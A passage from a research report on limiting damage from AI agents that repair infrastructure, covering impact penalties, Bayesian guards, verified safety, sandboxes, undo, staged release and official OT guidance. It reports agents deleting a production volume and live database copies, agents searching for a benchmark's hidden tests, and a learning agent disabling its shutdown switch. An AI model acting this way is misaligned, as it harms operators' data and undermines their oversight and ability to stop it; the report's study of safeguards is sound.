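where B is the largest advantage that any action has over the baseline in the agent's own scoring, and κ is the smallest penalty on any harmful action. If B is 1 and κ is 0.5, a weight of 2 is enough. If κ is 0.01, the weight has to be 100, which would also stop many useful actions. When a hidden dependency makes a harmful action look identical to the baseline to every overseer, κ is 0 and no weight is large enough.

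One reply is that calculating the penalty takes much less than a full forecast. The agent does not have to know which services will break, only that it is giving up options, which is often clear from the command. Deleting a volume that has no backup is irreversible no matter who uses it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions a guard called POLAR that blocks commands whose effects are hard to reverse. It also describes labels in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, that providers can use to mark a tool as read-only or destructive. These labels are advisory under the standard.

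This reply works for the PocketOS deletion, which a rule about irreversible commands would have caught, but not for the column rename in the earlier example. A rename looks easy to reverse, and only someone who knows about the hidden reader can see the lost option, a working "reports" service.

### When doing nothing is the harmful option

Both measures need a baseline, and a badly chosen one rewards strange behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. An infrastructure agent with this baseline might block the scheduled removal of expired records.

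If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent can have a reason to undo its own work. In another game, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase keeps adding to the penalty. The agent can avoid further penalties by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break.

Both research groups therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that one step. This removes the incentive to undo a rescue, but it can miss delayed effects. In one of Turner and colleagues' games, a switch shuts the agent down after two steps unless the agent disables it. The penalty for disabling the switch should be 250 points by their formula, but the one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, because an agent that waits one step can still disable the switch afterwards. The agent that learned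 from experience failed this game.

The planning agents compared consequences nine steps ahead. Krakovna and colleagues include all later steps but give less weight to distant ones. In both approaches, the forecast has to reach far enough ahead to include the damage.

An outage causes a more basic problem, because doing nothing then does damage too. In the earlier example, suppose the disk is failing and the data will be gone by the next step unless the agent restarts the service now. The first two auxiliary goals then have a value of 0 under inaction, and the third stays at 0.7. The scores change as follows, with 0 for doing nothing in every row:

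| Measure and situation | Restart | Delete the volume |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, normal | 1 | 0.5 |
| Relative reachability, disk failing | 1 | 1 |
| Attainable utility preservation, normal | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Attainable utility preservation, disk failing | −1.71 | 0.57 |

With attainable utility preservation, the agent would now delete the volume. The restart receives a large penalty because it saves data that inaction would lose. The deletion receives almost no penalty because the data would be lost under inaction too. Relative reachability ignores gains, so it does not penalize the restart, but it does not penalize the deletion either.

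A different baseline can fix this. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy to compare an agent with an agent that always hands the decision to a person. If an engineer would have restarted the service in time, the agent's restart matches the baseline and scores 1, while the deletion scores 0.15. But if the engineer needs twenty minutes and the disk fails in ten, this baseline is no better than doing nothing.

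Overman and Bayati assume that their baseline action does no harm, an assumption that fails in an outage. In the adventure games, which have no option to do nothing, they used the available action with the fewest violations as the baseline and counted only violations beyond that minimum. An infrastructure agent could likewise compare every repair with the least damaging one, but it would have to forecast the damage from each repair, which is the difficulty the penalty was meant to ease.

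### Rejecting an action that a plausible model predicts will do harm

An agent that is unsure who uses a storage volume can factor that uncertainty into its decision. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a set of candidate models of the world, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will do harm. Evidence changes how credible each model is. A guard rejects the action if a sufficiently credible model predicts harm, even if the most credible one does not.

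They prove a limit on the true probability of harm. With probability at least 1 − δ, it holds at every step that

P(harm) ≤ max over models i of [ P(i | data) × P(harm | i) ] / (δ × P(true model)),

where P(true model) is the credibility that the true model had before any data came in.

For example, an agent may have two models of the volume: one in which only the test environment uses it, so deleting it is harmless, and one in which production shares it, so deleting it certainly does harm. Both start with a credibility of 1/2, and δ is 0.1. If the evidence so far has reduced the credibility of the "shared" model to 10%, the limit is 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. If the agent then looks up which machines use the volume, and the answer reduces the "shared" model to 0.1%, the limit falls to 2%. Records of a thousand restarts would not have lowered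 the limit, because both models predict them equally well, which is the identification problem described earlier.

The guard also needs a credibility threshold below which it ignores a model. For the true model to stay above the threshold with probability at least 1 − δ, the threshold must be lower than δ times that model's initial credibility. With δ = 0.1, this means below 5% for two equally credible models and below 0.01% for 1,000. An operator who considers many possible hidden dependencies therefore has to let very unlikely models block actions, so the guard will reject more harmless actions.

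The guarantee holds only if the true model is on the list. If every candidate omits the dependency on production, P(true model) is 0 and the formula gives no limit. The guard would not detect the omission and would approve the command, because all its candidates would predict a harmless deletion. More data would only show which of the wrong models fits best.

An operator could add a model in which something unlisted relies on the resource. This model has to distinguish between actions, because if it predicts harm from all of them, the agent can never act. If it predicts harm only from irreversible actions, it blocks the deletion and allows the restart, but it also allows the rename.

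### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter standard for AI systems in critical roles. It has three parts: a world model that describes how actions affect the world, a safety specification that states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI system meets the specification in the world model. Above certain levels of risk or capability, they want developers to have to show that their systems are safe, as the builders of other safety-critical systems already do.

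In the volume example, a specification might forbid any action by the agent that raises the probability of losing customer data by more than one in a million. The verifier would then reject the deletion if, according to the world model, the volume held the only copy of that data.

Such a proof covers only the system as modeled and the properties specified. If the model omits the dependency on production, the deletion can still destroy the data even though the proof is valid. The specification can also be incomplete; for example, a proof that no data will be lost does not rule out a thirteen-hour interruption.

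In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme on such guarantees, Ammann's example of a specification is a limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. This limit has the same baseline problem. The data on the failing disk would be lost anyway, so deleting the volume adds no harm and satisfies the specification.

Ammann's plan includes two partial remedies for incomplete models. First, models should be able to represent uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability. A model could then leave open whether an unknown service uses the volume, and the verifier could not prove that the deletion is safe. Second, software should check during operation whether observations still fit the model. This could expose a missing dependency that leaves a trace, such as unexplained traffic, but if the first trace is a service that fails after a deletion, the warning comes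 too late to prevent the deletion.

### Where ARIA's programme stands

The programme belongs to Britain's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and has a budget of £59 million. When it began in 2024, its aims were to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Electricity grids were among the intended uses.

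ARIA has since stopped the selection for its machine-learning strand. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the needed skills anyway. According to Ammann, his successor, the £18 million set aside for the strand went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

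ARIA will not hold a planned second funding round for uses that combine software with physical systems, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. It is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Applications for further cybersecurity funding close on 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The whole programme is due to end in late 2027.

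Its grid work included SAGEflex, a University of Oxford project on coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and batteries in Britain's power system. The project aimed to give grid operators the confidence to use groups of learning agents with safeguards (University of Oxford, 2025). Its listed end date is 26 May 2026 (University of Oxford, *SAGEflex*). ARIA let the first-round projects run to completion and considered extending a few. Ammann's plan, updated in May 2026, still lists grid modelling and energy dispatch as possible applications, but only after the initial work on cybersecurity.

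Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. It would protect a grid against attackers but would not predict what happens when an authorized agent opens a power line.

Dalrymple himself doubts that guarantees for advanced AI will arrive soon enough. In a Guardian interview quoted in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he said that the science needed to make such systems reliable was unlikely to be ready in time, given the economic pressure. The next best option, he said, was to "control and mitigate the downsides".

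## Trials of sandboxes, staged release and undo

An operator who cannot prove that a repair is safe can still try it on a copy of the system, apply it to a small part first, or undo it if it goes wrong. Researchers have tested several of these safeguards with AI agents, mostly on demonstration applications.

### Simulating a repair before carrying it out

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, describe GuardedAct, which treats the repairs a language model proposes as untrusted code. It works in four steps:

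1. The language model receives a diagnosis, the dependency graph and recent measurements, and proposes a ranked list of repairs. It can choose only from five typed actions, each with a named target: restart a service, drain it of traffic, shift traffic elsewhere, limit the rate of requests, or roll back a configuration.
2. A digital twin, built from simple stand-ins for the services, replays the last five minutes of measurements. It applies the repair and simulates the next 60 seconds.
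3. A program calculates the blast radius from the simulation.
4. A gate either carries out the repair or sends it to a person.

The blast radius of action a is

B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a),

where the sum runs over all services within three links of the target. The weight w(s) is the traffic of service s on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the share of the simulated time that s spends degraded. A service counts as degraded if its slowest requests take over 50% longer than before or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. Suppose a restart degrades a service with weight 0.5 for half the simulation and another with weight 0.2 for all of it. Together they add 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.45 to the blast radius.

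The gate combines the blast radius with a reversibility score r(a), which Cai and colleagues set from 30 recorded recoveries. The result is the rollback confidence,

RC(a) = 1 − (B(a) / B_max) × (1 − r(a)),

where B_max is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the incident. GuardedAct carries out the repair by itself if RC is at least 0.6.

Cai and colleagues tested the system on a demonstration social network with 30 microservice pods (the units in which the cluster runs its services). In 500 trials, they injected each of five faults 100 times: an overloaded processor, a slow service, a memory leak, a wrong rate limit and an unsteady network connection.

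| Measure | Language model acts directly | Fixed rules | Typed actions only | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Collateral damage | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Average time to recover | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.0% |

Collateral damage, the percentage of previously unaffected services that were degraded after the repair, fell by 20.4 points in total. More than half of that drop, 11.4 points, came from limiting the model to five typed actions, before any forecast was used.

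All 500 trials used the same application and the same five faults, so they are weak evidence about other systems. They also exclude type novelty by design, because the model can propose only the types of action on the list.

### Why the gate can pass a damaging repair

The gate measures each repair's blast radius relative to the largest among the repairs proposed for the same incident, so it can pass a repair with a large blast radius. For example, restarts have a reversibility of 0.10, so a restart with 40% of the largest radius scores 1 − 0.4 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.64. It passes whether the largest radius is tiny or covers the whole system.

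Adding a much worse proposal can make a bad one acceptable. If a restart with a radius of 4 is the only proposal, its own radius is the maximum, so it scores 0.10 and goes to a person. If the model also proposes something with a radius of 10, the same restart scores 0.64 and the gate carries it out.

The formula also gives each type of action its own limit:

| Action | Reversibility | Passes if its radius is at most |
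|---|---|---|
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | any size |
| Rate limiting | 0.45 | 73% of the largest |
| Traffic shifting | 0.30 | 57% of the largest |
| Drain | 0.20 | 50% of the largest |
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% of the largest |

A configuration rollback always scores at least 0.90, so it passes even if the simulation shows every service failing. GuardedAct labels repairs as low, medium or high risk using fixed limits from 50 past incidents, but the gate's decision formula leaves the label out. An operator could add an absolute limit, like the one in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*.

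The published results raise further doubts about what the gate contributes. When Cai and colleagues removed it, recovery fell by 14 to 20 percentage points, which they attribute to risky repairs causing new failures. When they instead loosened it by lowering the threshold to 0.3, so that only 5% of actions went to a person, recovery rose to 94%. If each trial involved one action, removing the gate could change the outcome of at most another 5% of trials, far too few to explain a drop from 94% to about 70%. The two experiments may have differed in some way that the paper does not describe.

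It is also unclear how the paper counts the 35% of actions that went to people. Some of those cases must count as recovered, since 87.4% of trials recovered and only 65% of actions were automatic. Suppose again that each trial involved one action, and that every case sent to a person counted as a recovery without damage. The automatic repairs would then have a recovery rate of (87.4 − 35) / 65 = 81% and a collateral damage rate of 5.2 / 65 = 8%. The damage rate would still be lower than the 14.2% with typed actions alone, but the recovery rate would be only slightly higher than the 78% with typed actions alone.

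The twin and the blast-radius formula both rely on one dependency graph that Cai and colleagues assume is complete, so both would miss a hidden reader such as "reports". Cai and colleagues add that a repair aimed at the wrong service can still pass if it looks harmless in the simulation.

### Typed actions in a second trial

*Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) also restricts agents to a short list of seven actions. Agents write plans from these actions, and a small trusted program checks and executes each plan. Every action on the list has a declared way to undo it. For example, removing three copies of a service undoes adding three, and an instruction to drain traffic must come with one to restore it. The program blocks irreversible actions unless a person authorizes them separately.

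The program also limits which services a plan may touch. It uses recent request traces to work out which services must restart together and which need their traffic drained first. In Bindschaedler's analysis of traces from Alibaba, a restart affects 8 services at the median, but 59 at the 99th percentile and 177 at most.

In simulation, typed actions cut the rate at which agents caused harm from 77% to 4%. In online experiments with two demonstration applications, unconstrained agents caused harm 90% of the time and constrained agents never did. These rates are not comparable with the 25.6% for direct execution in the GuardedAct trial, which is a share of services.

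Raising or lowering the limits on group size and traffic by half did not change the harm. Bindschaedler explains that the safety of a repair depends on the list of actions rather than the exact limits. This agrees with the GuardedAct results, where the typed list also accounted for much of the safety benefit.

An agent whose short list allows only restarts and traffic changes cannot repair a damaged database or add a missing network route, so someone else has to. Bindschaedler also found that the agent could slow recovery, because some services restart automatically before a language model has finished its diagnosis. A good graph is still necessary, because the trusted program enforces the wrong boundaries if the traces are incomplete.

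### Undoing a failed repair

STRATUS is a set of agents that repair cloud services and reverse their own failed attempts. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built it around a rule called transactional no-regression: after each attempted repair, the system must be no worse off than before. They measure how bad a state s is by its severity,

μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines,

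where the weights are positive numbers and a total crash has infinite severity. A repair then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent records the current state and its severity.
2. It carries out at most 20 commands, while no other STRATUS agent may change anything.
3. It measures the severity again and keeps the repair if the number is the same or lower.
4. If the severity has risen, a separate undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last.

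In one of the paper's examples, an agent attempts an upgrade with a faulty software image. The severity rises from 15 to 24 when the agent stops the old version and to 30 when it starts the new one, so the undo agent restores the state with severity 15. The first agent can then try something else.

The undo agent uses a stack, a list that stores the earlier state of each resource a command changes. This suits Kubernetes, a widely used system for running services on clusters of machines. Kubernetes continually adjusts a cluster to match a written description, so restoring the old description usually brings back the old arrangement. STRATUS rejects commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, when an agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead.

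Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two collections of simulated failures. Using GPT-4o, it repaired 9 of 13 failures in AIOpsLab, while the best other agent repaired 6. In ITBench it repaired 50% of 18 failures, compared with 9.2% for that benchmark's own agent. The ITBench result overstates how well STRATUS repairs failures, because in eight problems it just restarted the failing parts, which worked because the injected faults did not survive a restart. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not work in real systems, where a wrong setting or a broken disk would still be there.

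The most informative experiment removed STRATUS's ability to undo failed repairs. STRATUS repaired 2 of the 13 AIOpsLab failures when it had a single attempt, 3 when it could retry without undoing the failed attempt, and 9 when it undid the failed attempt before retrying. Retrying without undo also took longer than retrying with it. The sample is small, but the difference between 3 and 9 is large and suggests that failed repairs make later ones harder.

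Results are more mixed on a newer benchmark, *SREGym*. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) ran STRATUS with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 90 failures and compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent using the same model. They repeated the test with noise, meaning brief unrelated disturbances such as a restarting service. The table shows the share of runs in which each agent repaired the failure.

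| Failures | STRATUS | STRATUS with noise | Claude Code | Claude Code with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| 13 of kinds absent from the older benchmarks | 59.0% | 30.8% | 74.4% | 76.9% |

Clark and colleagues attribute STRATUS's 78.5% rate, the highest in the study, to undo, but they did not test STRATUS without it. Claude Code came close to that rate without undo and did much better on the new kinds of failure. Noise might mislead STRATUS in particular, because an unrelated alert can raise the severity and cause STRATUS to undo a good repair, but the experiment did not check this.

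### What a severity score leaves out

The no-regression rule covers only what the severity score measures. In the column example, renaming the column breaks "reports", but if no alert monitors "reports", the severity stays the same and STRATUS keeps the rename. The rule also allows a repair to cause new damage as long as the total score does not rise. For example, a repair that clears five alerts but sets off three new ones in another service passes because it lowers the total by two.

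The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during a repair. Chen and colleagues prove that severity never exceeds its starting value in the states that other agents can see, which exclude the states between the first command and the end of the undo. Customers do experience those states, and in the faulty image example they would experience severities of 24 and 30 before the system returned to 15.

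The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that nobody else changes the system in the meantime. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is hard in practice, especially for data inside applications and interactions with outside systems. Undo may also fail to stop a retry storm, because restoring the old setting does not remove the retries.

The check also takes place right after the repair, so it may miss problems that appear later. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 combinations of agent and model 12 tasks on real and virtual machines, such as recovering a damaged database or a failed storage array, with three attempts each. Programs then checked whether the repair worked, whether it lasted (for example, through a restart), and whether the agent had cleaned up. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the repair worked, 80.9% on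 durability and 38.9% on cleanup. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, so it may not be typical.

One task came from a real incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server's new identity did not match the central register. Several agents corrected the mismatch but made a neighbouring server unreachable, which a check on the original fault alone would have missed.

Gao and colleagues also had a language model search the agents' commands for dangerous ones, and it flagged 27 of 16,511. Most were attempts to find the benchmark's tests, but three were destructive file operations, including deleting live database copies that the agent was supposed to repair. The search was incomplete, so 27 is a minimum.

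### Effects that no undo reaches

Undo relies on the records a computer keeps, so it cannot reverse every effect of an action. It cannot recover deleted data if no copy exists. A sent email stays in the recipient's inbox, and people who saw a password that an agent published still know it after the agent removes the page. If a command makes a pump run dry or a transformer overheat, restoring the old setting does not repair the damage. Undo also cannot make up for the hours customers have already spent without a service.

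Many actions fall between these and a fully reversible change. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line controlled by a language model, notes that some services allow an action to be undone only within a time limit, and that a cloud provider may reverse an action without refunding its cost. It proposes that services state these conditions in their replies. A service that calls another would pass on the earlier of the two deadlines, so an agent would know how long it had to undo the action.

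Even inspecting a system can destroy data. In one InfraBench task, recent changes to a database existed only in a separate log file. Opening the database normally could make the database program process that log and discard what the agent needed for the recovery. Agents in 13 of the 18 combinations made this kind of mistake. A safeguard that lets an agent read freely and checks only its changes would not have stopped them.

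Another approach is to delay effects that cannot be undone. *Cordon* (Chen and Dong, 2026) describes a system in which an agent makes its reversible changes in a shadow copy, while its messages and other outward actions wait in an outbox. The system releases them only after it has checked the whole task. This works for an email, but an agent that needs a new server's address to continue has to create the server first.

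Each action on an outside service needs its own reverse command to undo it. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports that restoring files after a failed step slowed an agent by 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per operation. The paper notes that restoring files does not shut down a rented cloud server, so the sandbox would have to send the provider a command to end the rental. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a newer system called Planarian records reverse commands as the agent works, but it can undo an action only if the reverse command exists and succeeds.

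Undo can also do harm when the agent made no mistake. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests agents by falsely accusing them of one. In one of its tasks, the harmful response is to replace a working version with an older, defective one. In another, it is to delete a valid reminder and then publish a false cancellation. Someone therefore needs to check the effects of an undo as well.

### When an agent does not know whether its action happened

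An agent has to know what it did before it can undo or repeat it. Suppose it asks a payment company to charge a customer $1,200. The company does, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent sees only an error, and if it tries again, the customer is charged twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) created this situation in 12 workflows, including payments, database changes and cloud operations. It ran each workflow twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a lost reply, to separate agents that could not do the task from agents that could not recover. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs. In the cases where they had succeeded normally, they recovered from the lost reply only 46.7% of the time. When they simply repeated the command, they caused a duplicate effect in 53.3% of all trials.

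A standard remedy is to attach an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when an agent repeats a request, so that the receiving service can recognize the repeat and not carry it out again. This worked every time in the three workflows whose services supported keys, but most services in the test ignored them, so the overall rate of duplicates fell only to 45.4%. Keeping a local log of commands helped even less (51.7%), because the log does not record what the service did with them.

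The main experiment used two small, old models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Sah and colleagues found the same gap between ability and recovery in newer commercial models. Even a better model cannot tell from an error message whether a charge went through, although it might ask the payment company before retrying.

If an operator restores an agent to an earlier saved state, the agent loses its record of what it has done since then and may repeat those actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that saving and restoring an agent is safe only if the system also records which outside effects have already taken place.

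### Staged release and how long it takes to detect harm

A staged release applies a change first to a small part of a system, called the canary, and widens it only if measurements stay normal. The canary shows which component breaks, so the operator does not have to forecast it, but still has to decide how long to wait before widening the release.

Suppose a website receives 1,000 requests a second, and one in 1,000 normally fails. An agent's new configuration would double the failure rate to two in 1,000. The operator sends 1% of the traffic, or 10 requests a second, to servers with the new configuration.

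After 10,000 requests, the operator expects 10 failures if the configuration is harmless and 20 if it is harmful. Both numbers vary by chance. The operator can choose an alarm level that a harmless change would reach only about 1.4% of the time and then calculate, with the Poisson distribution for rare independent events, how often a harmful change would reach it:

| Requests to the canary | Waiting time | Alarm at | Chance of catching the harmful change |
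|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 18 failures | 70% |
| 20,000 | 33 minutes | 31 failures | 94% |
| 40,000 | 67 minutes | 55 failures | 99.9% |

In 67 minutes, the harmful configuration would cause about 40 extra failures in the canary, compared with about 4,000 if it were released to everyone at once. A more harmful change would show up sooner. If it made one request in ten fail, the canary would probably reach 18 failures within about 20 seconds.

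Real failures often come in bursts, so an operator would need more requests than the table shows. At these levels, an agent that makes 100 harmless changes a day would set off one or two false alarms daily. An agent repairing a system during an outage also cannot wait an hour to find out whether its repair is safe.

An operator testing an agent also has to test what happens after the alarm. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, argues that an evaluation should specify the limits, the measurements that detect a breach, the rollback action and the time allowed for it. An agent that detects the 18 failures but does not restore the old configuration fails the test.

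*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* describes agents that repair devices in Microsoft's production cloud network. After a repair, an agent monitors the device for a set period and restores a saved configuration if the device's health declines. The system limits how many devices can be affected at once. If repairs for one kind of incident fail too often, the system automatically reduces the agents' authority to handle that kind of incident. The paper claims that the agents resolve over 90% of well-understood incidents and that no action exceeded its predicted blast radius.

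This is a company's account of its own system, and it does not give the number of actions. That number matters because if 1% of actions caused harm, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no harm in 300 independent actions. More generally, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* finds that the evidence for safeguards such as rollback in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

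### When a staged release misses the damage

Some changes cannot be made to 1% of a system. The database in the column example has one set of columns, so a rename takes effect for every reader at once. Deleting a volume or changing a central address record can't be done gradually either. A staged release protects a system only if everything the change affects is also released in stages, and Cloudflare's faulty file was not.

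Damage can also appear after the canary period. If "reports" runs once a month, a one-hour trial at a random time has about a 1 in 720 chance of including it. A slow memory leak also looks harmless for the first hour. Kaffes writes in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that it might take hours or days for someone to notice an agent's mistake. An operator who wants to undo such mistakes therefore has to keep the old version available for that long.

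A third problem is that some limits are exceeded only at full release. Suppose a database can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 600, and a new version of a service would add 500 if all servers ran it. The early stages of the release would stay within the database's capacity, but the full release would raise the load to 1,100 requests a second and overload it.

| Share of servers with the new version | Load on the database | Result |
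|---|---|---|
| 1% | 605 | normal |
| 10% | 650 | normal |
| 50% | 850 | normal |
| 100% | 1,100 | overload |

The first three stages pass and the fourth fails. The operator could have foreseen this at the first stage by measuring the extra load instead of waiting for errors. If 1% of the servers add 5 requests a second, all of them will add about 500. But that calculation is itself a forecast, and it works only if the operator knows that the database is the bottleneck and how much load it can handle.

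An operator who compares the old and new servers can also miss harm to components they share. If the new version slows a database that all servers use, requests fail in both groups, so the operator will see no difference and may widen the release. Comparing both groups' failure rates with those from the hour before the change would reveal the problem.

### Permissions, delayed deletion and backups

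Other safeguards do not depend on a forecast or on noticing harm in time. The simplest is to give an agent only the permissions its task requires. *OpenKedge* (2026) describes a simulated test in which an agent proposed switching off a server that it had wrongly identified as unused. A policy program checked a live record of the cloud's resources, found that other components depended on the server, and rejected the proposal. That check needs an accurate record. OpenKedge also gives an agent short-lived credentials that cover only the approved change, so a mistaken command aimed at any other resource fails even if nobody knows what depends on that resource.

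Narrow permissions cannot help when the change assigned to the agent is itself harmful, but limiting how fast the agent acts can still reduce the damage. For example, Bindschaedler's system restarts at most five services at a time, so one bad plan cannot take down everything at once.

Delayed deletion lets a person reverse a deletion for a while. It works best if the system makes the resource, such as a storage volume, unavailable immediately and erases it later. Any service that still uses the resource then fails while the data still exists, which reveals hidden dependencies before the loss is permanent.

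The delay before a deletion becomes permanent has to be longer than the time it takes to notice the loss. After the PocketOS incident, Railway applied its 48-hour recovery period to deletions by software as well. That would cover a service in constant use, whose owner would notice within minutes, but a job that runs once a month has only about a 1 in 15 chance of running in that time. A delay of 35 days would cover every monthly job, though not a yearly one. During the delay, the operator has to pay for the storage, and an agent that deletes files to make room on a full disk gains no space unless the system moves the files elsewhere, as STRATUS does.

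Backups can restore data that an agent overwrites or deletes, but only if the agent can't destroy the backups too. At PocketOS, the backups were on the volume that the agent deleted. An agent's credentials might allow it to create backups but never to remove them. Restoring a backup still loses any changes made since it was taken, which can be up to a day's worth if backups are nightly.

An operator also has to know that the copy works. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the rollback procedure, which should include saved configurations, matching software versions and any steps needed to convert the data. In the column example, the operator would have to restore the database and "orders" together.

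## Official guidance and expert judgement for critical infrastructure

Power stations, waterworks and factories run on operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. A mistake by an AI agent in these systems can cause physical damage that restoring a backup can't undo. Several governments have published advice on using AI in OT. Most of it is voluntary, and it is based more on experience and judgement than on trials.

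### What changes when software controls equipment

A wrong command to a valve can burst a pipe, and reversing the command doesn't repair it. Staged release is also harder, because a town with a single pumping station can't try a change on 1% of it the way a website can send 1% of its traffic to a new configuration. Much of the equipment is old and doesn't record data in standard formats, which leaves less data for training a consequence predictor and makes a digital twin harder to keep up to date.

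Operators need to be able to take over by hand, and they need enough time to do it. Suppose a water tank has room for another 300 cubic metres. An agent opens the inlet valve too far, and the tank gains 400 cubic metres an hour, so it will overflow in 45 minutes. An alarm sounds once the tank has gained 100 cubic metres, which takes 15 minutes. A technician then needs 40 minutes to drive to the site and close the valve, so the tank overflows for ten minutes.

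A mechanical limit on the gain would have worked without anyone forecasting what the agent would do wrong. If it had kept the gain to 250 cubic metres an hour, the tank would have taken 72 minutes to fill. The alarm would have sounded after 24 minutes, and the technician would have closed the valve after 64, eight minutes before the tank was full.

### The joint guidance on AI in operational technology

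The most detailed official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, and the nine agencies represent seven countries. The advice is voluntary and leaves existing legal duties in place, so a grid operator bound by the N-1 rule must still satisfy it when an AI system proposes the switching.

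The guidance explicitly covers AI agents, but its two worked examples are about systems that only advise. One is a fictional plan to predict the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, where the main risk is that someone replaces a part too early. The other explains how to monitor a maintenance system that can read data but not change anything. The guidance gives only general principles for agents that can act, such as by opening a circuit breaker.

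The firmest of these principles is that large language models almost certainly should not make physical safety decisions in OT, because they can invent plausible but false information. CISA and its partners also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since a problem can grow before anyone notices. If an AI system changes control logic, they recommend using safety thresholds or readings from separate sensors to trigger human involvement.

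They also prefer network designs that send data out of the OT network without giving the AI system a permanent way in. An AI system on the far end of a one-way link can recommend closing a valve but cannot close it. This only partly avoids the problem of untried actions by agents, because a person can still carry out a bad recommendation, as reportedly happened at Amazon.

Operators should keep an inventory of their AI components and of everything that relies on them. This inventory shows what will fail if the AI system stops working. To predict what will fail if the AI system stops a cooling pump, operators also need a list of the machines the pump cools.

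Engineering drawings and asset lists often contain that information, but the agencies rank them among the data most valuable to attackers. The agencies also advise against sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially those hosted by outside companies. An operator who follows this advice may have to withhold drawings that an agent needs to forecast the effects of its actions. Running the model on the operator's own computers would reduce this problem, though a stolen copy of a complete dependency graph would still help an attacker.

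Operators should test first on simple equipment, then on realistic copies that include real hardware, and only then on the live system. Simulated controllers can speed up testing when physical effects don't matter. With valves, those effects usually matter, and a simulated controller may accept a command to close a valve without showing the pressure surge in the pipe.

These tests are used to approve an AI system before it goes into service. An agent that passes can still later propose an action that no test covered. The agencies partly address this by recommending continued checks in simulation, and warn that models become less accurate when conditions differ from their training data.

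Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance which results would trigger the switch, and their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI system. The agencies add that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run the equipment without it.

None of this comes with measurements of how much damage the practices prevent. Some, such as keeping manual control available, are sensible whatever measurements would show. Others have drawbacks that the operator would want to weigh against the benefit. For example, requiring a person's approval for each action delays the response in an emergency.

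### NIST's planned profile and the EU AI Act

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and in April 2026 it announced a version for critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes the new version's scope as information technology, operational technology (OT) and industrial control systems. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the new version will point operators to practices "to consider", so it will also be voluntary. NIST is revising the general framework at the same time.

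The intended uses listed by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) include digital twins that help manage critical data centres during emergencies, and AI systems that lose performance gradually under bad conditions and alert a supervisor. An operator would have to check such a twin's predictions for emergencies in particular, because a twin that matches a data centre on normal days may be wrong about one that has lost half its cooling.

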